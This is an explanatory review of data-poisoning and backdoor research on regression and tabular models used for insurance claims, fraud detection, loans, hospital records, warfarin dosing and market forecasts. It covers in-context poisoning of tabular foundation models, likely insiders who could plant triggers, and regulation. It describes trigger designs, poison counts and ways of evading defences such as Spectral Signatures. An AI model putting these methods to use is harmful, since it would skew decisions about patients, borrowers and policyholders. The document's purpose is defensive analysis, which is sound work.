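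Müller and colleagues also found that TRIM works well only if the defender correctly guesses the share of poisoned records. Too low a guess leaves some poisoned records in, and too high a guess removes genuine records. Their own version, iTrim, searches for the right share. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who also tries to keep each false record hard to detect. This attack, which also has no trigger, makes smaller changes to more records. Existing defences failed against it, and some left the model worse than no defence would have. The researchers' alternative, BayesClean, rejects records based on the uncertainty in a Bayesian linear model's predictions, and the defender doesn't need to know the poisoned share.

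### A pattern that lowers an insurance claim

Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*, planted patterns in a regression model. Several of them work at the German insurer Debeka, but they used a public health-insurance dataset whose original source they couldn't establish. After they removed duplicates, it had 13,904 customer records, with claims between 1,122 and 63,770. They trained a neural network and a set of boosted decision trees to predict a customer's claim from facts such as age, weight, city and job. In boosting, each small tree corrects the errors of the ones before it. Both models had a root mean squared error of about 2,200.

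They tried three patterns.

| Pattern | What the customer must match |
|---|---|
| 1 | Has heart disease, lives in York, works as an accountant |
| 2 | Has high blood pressure and diabetes, lives in Minneapolis |
| 3 | Is a woman who exercises regularly, with a set weight, body mass index and blood pressure |

For each pattern, Kühlem and colleagues wrote one record describing a smoker with a claim of 12,645. Smokers in this dataset tend to have much higher claims. This is a fixed-target attack because every planted record has the same claim amount, but they judge it by how far the prediction falls rather than how close it comes to 12,645.

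One planted record among about 11,000 halved the models' prediction for that record. To find out whether the models had learned the pattern or just memorised one customer, the researchers made up 20 test customers who matched the pattern but differed in most other fields. The median prediction for these customers also dropped quickly as the researchers added copies of the planted record, up to 30. In a second series, they varied the other fields in each planted record, which makes the poison harder to spot, and the effect on the test customers was similar. Error on ordinary customers hardly changed in any of the attacks.

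The theory of averaged label changes suggests why a single record can do this. In that theory, the effect depends on the false share of the records that carry the trigger, and pattern 1 is very rare. The dataset has 91 cities, 35 jobs and ten entries for disease, which makes nearly 32,000 combinations, so it may contain no genuine record of a heart patient in York who works as an accountant. The neural network was also close to memorising its training data, with a typical error of about 290 on the training records and 2,100 on the validation records. Still, cutting the network from 52,291 weights to 2,641 made no clear difference to the attack, although smaller trees did resist it better.

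Because the patterns are so rare, the stable test error is less reassuring for the attacker than it looks. If the fields are independent and evenly spread, there is only about a 4% chance that any of the 1,391 test customers matches pattern 1. The test also gives little information about customers who nearly match a pattern, such as accountants in York with healthy hearts, whose claims the models may now underestimate too. The planted record for pattern 3 gives an age of 74, but the oldest customer in the dataset is 64, so a simple range check would have caught it.

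### Why the fraud models were harder to attack

The same researchers tried to make two fraud detectors pass fraudulent car-insurance claims. Both are classifiers that flag a claim if its fraud score is above 0.5. In most cases, it took at least 200 identical planted records, in a training set of 12,335, to bring even the planted record's own score below 0.5. The exception was an attack that used a misspelt Mercedes entry, which occurred only three times in the training data. In that attack, 40 copies were enough to bring the planted record's score below 0.5 on the neural network, but it still took more than 200 to affect other claims with the same pattern reliably. When the researchers varied the planted records, the attacks mostly failed, even with 1,000 records.

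Kühlem and colleagues offer several reasons. The fraud data have more fields, and fewer rare values that strongly influence the prediction. The fraud network is also much simpler, with 701 weights. They had also tuned the detectors to catch as much fraud as possible, accepting many false alarms.

In the paper's fraud-detection experiments, the boosted trees gave each fraudulent record about 60 times the weight of an honest one, and the network gave it 16 times. The attacker's records were labeled "not fraud", so each had little weight. Every leaf of a fraud-detection tree also had to contain at least 170 training records, so 100 identical planted records could never fill a leaf on their own. When the researchers lowered this minimum to 20 and made other changes that increased the model's complexity, the model became much easier to attack. Leaf size can't fully explain the original model's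 resistance to attack, though, because the health-claim trees had a minimum of 27 and a single record still changed their predictions.

The contrast also comes partly from how the attacks are scored. Every dollar cut from the predicted claim counts as progress for a regression attack, while lowering a fraud score from 0.9 to 0.6 counts as a failure. One pair of datasets is not enough to conclude that regressors are generally easier to backdoor than classifiers.

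Even for the health models, the researchers list practical obstacles. They consider the biggest to be getting a record into the training data. The insurer may then remove duplicates, reject outliers, or drop the field the pattern uses. The researchers themselves dropped many of the columns for individual cities and jobs when preparing data for the neural network, because these were too weakly related to claims. Without access to the model, the attacker also can't tell whether enough records got through.

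The backdoor is also awkward to use. Customers can misreport their weight slightly, but a false age or address could void the contract. The attacker therefore has to choose who will benefit before planting the pattern, and may need several patterns to make the attack worthwhile.

### Triggers in loan files and hospital records

Most backdoors in tabular financial or medical data change the predicted class. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a loan applicant who wants a model to predict that they will repay. The paper reports attacks on classifiers trained on four public datasets, one of them on loans. Setting a single field to a value just outside its normal range put nearly every triggered record in the attacker's class, usually with 3% or less of the training data poisoned. A less conspicuous trigger set three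 fields to their most common values, a combination that no clean record contained. It worked almost as well, and it resembles the insurance patterns closely enough that it might also work on a model that predicts an interest rate, though nobody seems to have tested that.

The best defence in those tests was Spectral Signatures, which looks for training examples that stand out in the model's internal features. It normally examines one class at a time, so a regression version would first need a way to group examples. Developing one may not be worthwhile, because *CatBack*, presented at a security conference in February 2026, evaded Spectral Signatures in more than 78% of cases. The attack turns categories such as job or city into numbers based on how common they are, which lets the attacker optimise one trigger across all the fields. It also worked on models trained with Google's commercial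 Vertex AI service, but again only on models that predict classes.

Backdoor attacks have also been tested on models trained on hospital records. *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks* (2021) reports a trigger that succeeded 97% of the time with 5% of the training data poisoned. In *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) used a particular set of missing values as the trigger. This needn't look strange, because patients rarely have every possible measurement on file. Their model predicts whether a patient will die, which is a classification task rather than a regression task.

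An arXiv search found no backdoored models that predict blood glucose or drug doses. The closest experiment on a medical quantity is the one-poison attack on predictions of patients' motor impairment. For market prices, an example is the backdoor in exchange-rate forecasts. In *Targeted Manipulation*, Luszczynski (2025) doubled the slope of the predicted trend in stock forecasts, but did this by altering the inputs of an unpoisoned model rather than planting a backdoor.

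| Field | Backdoor changes a number | Backdoor flips a class | Number changes without a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options and market prices | Option prices (Li and colleagues), exchange rates (BadTime) | Not covered here | Stock forecasts (Luszczynski) |
| Credit | None known | Loan repayment (Pleiter and colleagues) | Interest rates (Jagielski and colleagues) |
| House prices | None known | Not covered here | Sale prices (Jagielski and colleagues) |
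| Insurance | Health claims (Kühlem and colleagues) | Car-insurance fraud, mostly unsuccessful (Kühlem and colleagues) | Not covered here |
| Patient records | Parkinson's symptoms (the one-poison attack) | Risk of death (Joe and colleagues) | Not covered here |
| Drug doses and glucose | None known | None known | Warfarin (Jagielski and colleagues, Müller and colleagues) |

### Models that read their examples at prediction time

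Two studies from November 2026 concern tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on many tables, mostly artificial ones. To make a prediction for a new row, these models take that row and a set of labelled rows (the context) as input, without being trained on the task itself. Someone who can write to the context can therefore influence the very next prediction.

In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) attacked the models TabICL and TabPFN by adding an exact copy of the target row, with the wrong label, to their context. Averaged over 30 datasets, one copy reversed 53% of TabICL's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's. A copy with the right label reversed almost none. Results varied a lot between datasets. On a credit dataset, which was among the more resistant, one copy reversed only 3% of TabICL's predictions and 15% of TabPFN's, but three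 copies reversed 90% and 73%.

Each forged row affects one chosen case and there is no reusable trigger, so this isn't a backdoor in the usual sense. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) put a reusable trigger in the context. With 10 triggered rows among 2,000, one model classified about 96% of triggered attacks on a computer network as harmless traffic, and the other classified 99.7% that way. The trigger was obvious, with some fields set ten standard deviations above average.

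Both studies cover classification, but a regression model's prediction might be easier to shift. TabPFN classifies by a weighted vote of the rows in its context, so a forged row has to help one side win more than half of the weight. If a regression model averaged the target values in the same way, a forged house sale with a tenth of the weight and a price $300,000 too high would add $30,000 to the prediction. Alparslan cites a related proof that one altered row can force any prediction the attacker chooses in very simple models of this kind, which perform linear regression on their context.

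### From a shifted number to a decision

Some decisions depend on whether a prediction passes a cut-off. Suppose a lender approves loans with a predicted profit above zero, and the model predicts a loss of 150 dollars on one applicant. A backdoor that adds 200 dollars to the prediction turns it into a profit of 50 dollars, so the lender approves the loan. A backdoor that multiplies the prediction by 1.5 turns it into a loss of 225 dollars. Multiplying by a positive factor never changes the prediction's sign, so only the absolute shift matters when the cut-off is zero.

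Subtracting a fixed amount from a prediction and multiplying it by a fixed factor are almost interchangeable when the cut-off is well above zero. If a lender refuses anyone whose predicted interest rate is above 20%, subtracting two percentage points gets applicants with predictions of up to 22% approved, and multiplying by 0.9 gets those with up to 22.2% approved. The difference matters if the lender has different cut-offs for different products. At a cut-off of 10%, multiplying by 0.9 helps only applicants up to about 1.1 points above it, while subtracting two points still helps those up to two points above.

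When a lender approves loans by comparing a predicted score with a cut-off, the size of a shift in the score is a poor measure of the harm. A small shift doesn't affect most applicants, because their scores are far from the cut-off, but it can decide whether someone close to it gets the loan. Similarly, if a clinic starts treatment when a patient's predicted risk passes a certain level, a backdoor that slightly lowers every prediction would leave a few patients untreated without affecting most others.

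Other decisions change in proportion to the predicted number. Warfarin dosing is a good example because Müller and colleagues count a dose as acceptable if it is within 20% of the right one. The table below uses three weekly doses from the low end, middle and high end of the predictions in the 2018 study, assuming that the clean model gets them exactly right.

| Correct weekly dose | Plus 5 mg | Times 1.15 | Times 1.25 |
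|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 mg | 32% too high | 15% too high | 25% too high |
| 30 mg | 17% too high | 15% too high | 25% too high |
| 52.5 mg | 10% too high | 15% too high | 25% too high |

The absolute shift is dangerous mainly for patients on low doses. It pushes the dose outside the tolerance for everyone who needs less than 25 mg, and at least a quarter of the doses in that study were below this level. A relative shift affects all patients equally, so a factor of 1.15 leaves every dose within the tolerance and a factor of 1.25 leaves none. Because real predictions already have errors, a factor of 1.15 would also push many doses that were only slightly too high over the limit.

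For amounts of money, the comparison is often reversed. If an insurer charges 1.2 times the predicted claim, the three effects would change two customers' premiums as follows.

| Ordinary predicted claim | Ordinary premium | Claim minus 2,000 | Claim times 0.8 | Claim always 12,645 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6,000 | 3,600 | 4,800 | 15,174 |
| 40,000 | 48,000 | 45,600 | 38,400 | 15,174 |

The relative shift costs the insurer four times as much as the absolute shift on the high-premium customer, and half as much on the low-premium one. The fixed target from the insurance study saves the high-premium customer almost 33,000 but would more than double the low-premium customer's premium, so it only benefits customers whose prediction would be high without the backdoor. In trading, too, the loss from a relative shift grows with the size of the deal, because a firm that pays 1% too much loses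 1% of what it spends.

Few studies trace a false prediction through to the decisions based on it. Chen and colleagues did this for power forecasts by running the network operator's schedule on the false forecast. In medicine, the closest equivalent is the count of acceptable warfarin doses, which comes from an attack without a trigger.

### Who could plant the pattern, and who could use it

A backdoor is most plausible where one person can both poison the training data and present the trigger later. In insurance, that person is the broker. Kühlem and colleagues point to brokers and local branches as possible sources of false records, and brokers also fill in or submit new applications. Brokers have a motive too, because lower premiums bring more sales and higher bonuses. In credit, Alparslan describes an equivalent person who records past cases with their outcomes and also submits their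 own application. An ordinary applicant can only present the trigger, and needs help from someone inside the lender or at a firm that trains its model to poison the data.

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, an analysis from January 2026, lists radiology technicians, laboratory staff, data analysts and research coordinators among the people whose normal access would be enough to poison hospital data. It also considers a joint dataset from 50 institutions with 20,000 records each. If one institution adds 250 poisoned records, they make up 0.025% of the total, which the analysis describes as invisible to statistical checks. This is too pessimistic, because the same 250 records are more than 1% of what that institution sent, so checking each contributor separately would have a much better chance of detecting them.

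An outsider would find it harder to present the trigger to a medical model, because patients don't enter their own laboratory results and rarely know which ones the model uses. Staff who decide what to measure or leave blank could set off a trigger made of missing values, though it isn't obvious what most of them would gain. Müller and colleagues suggest that the motive could be a personal grudge, a company's wish to damage a competitor, or an investor's bet that the competitor's share price will fall.

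In market forecasting, the inputs are often public prices that many people can check, so a false training series or a false live price could be noticed. Luszczynski presents sample malware that alters the live inputs inside the software running the model, which could let an attacker insert a trigger without changing market prices. The option-pricing attack is again easier, since whoever proposes the contract chooses most of its terms.

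### Incidents and rules

The attacks described here are all experiments or hypothetical scenarios, not documented backdoors in working financial, insurance or medical models. Müller and colleagues write that data poisoning "has already been observed in real-life scenarios", but they cite two research papers for this and describe one of them as a demonstration on classifiers. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence of safety, because a good backdoor doesn't change a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, and a company that found one might not want to disclose it. Kühlem and colleagues think that outsiders pose a fairly low risk to internal models like theirs, but that insiders with access to the data and models could attack them comparatively easily.

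Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act requires measures to prevent and detect attacks on the training data and inputs of high-risk systems, which include those used to assess people's creditworthiness and to price life and health insurance. In the United States, NIST recommends access controls, data validation, and records that prove where the data came from and that nobody has changed it. Neither the Act nor NIST's guidance sets a limit on how far a prediction may shift.

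The rules are harder to apply to newer models. Alparslan notes that the rows a tabular foundation model reads at prediction time fall between the Act's definitions of training data and input data, and leaves the question to lawyers. These rows also make investigation harder, because an attacker can delete a forged row as soon as the model makes its prediction. Alparslan therefore recommends logging the rows used for each prediction and checking them beforehand for copies of the case being predicted. In experiments, this check found every forged row, with false alarms on about 2% of ordinary cases, but it wouldn't find a row that only resembles the case.
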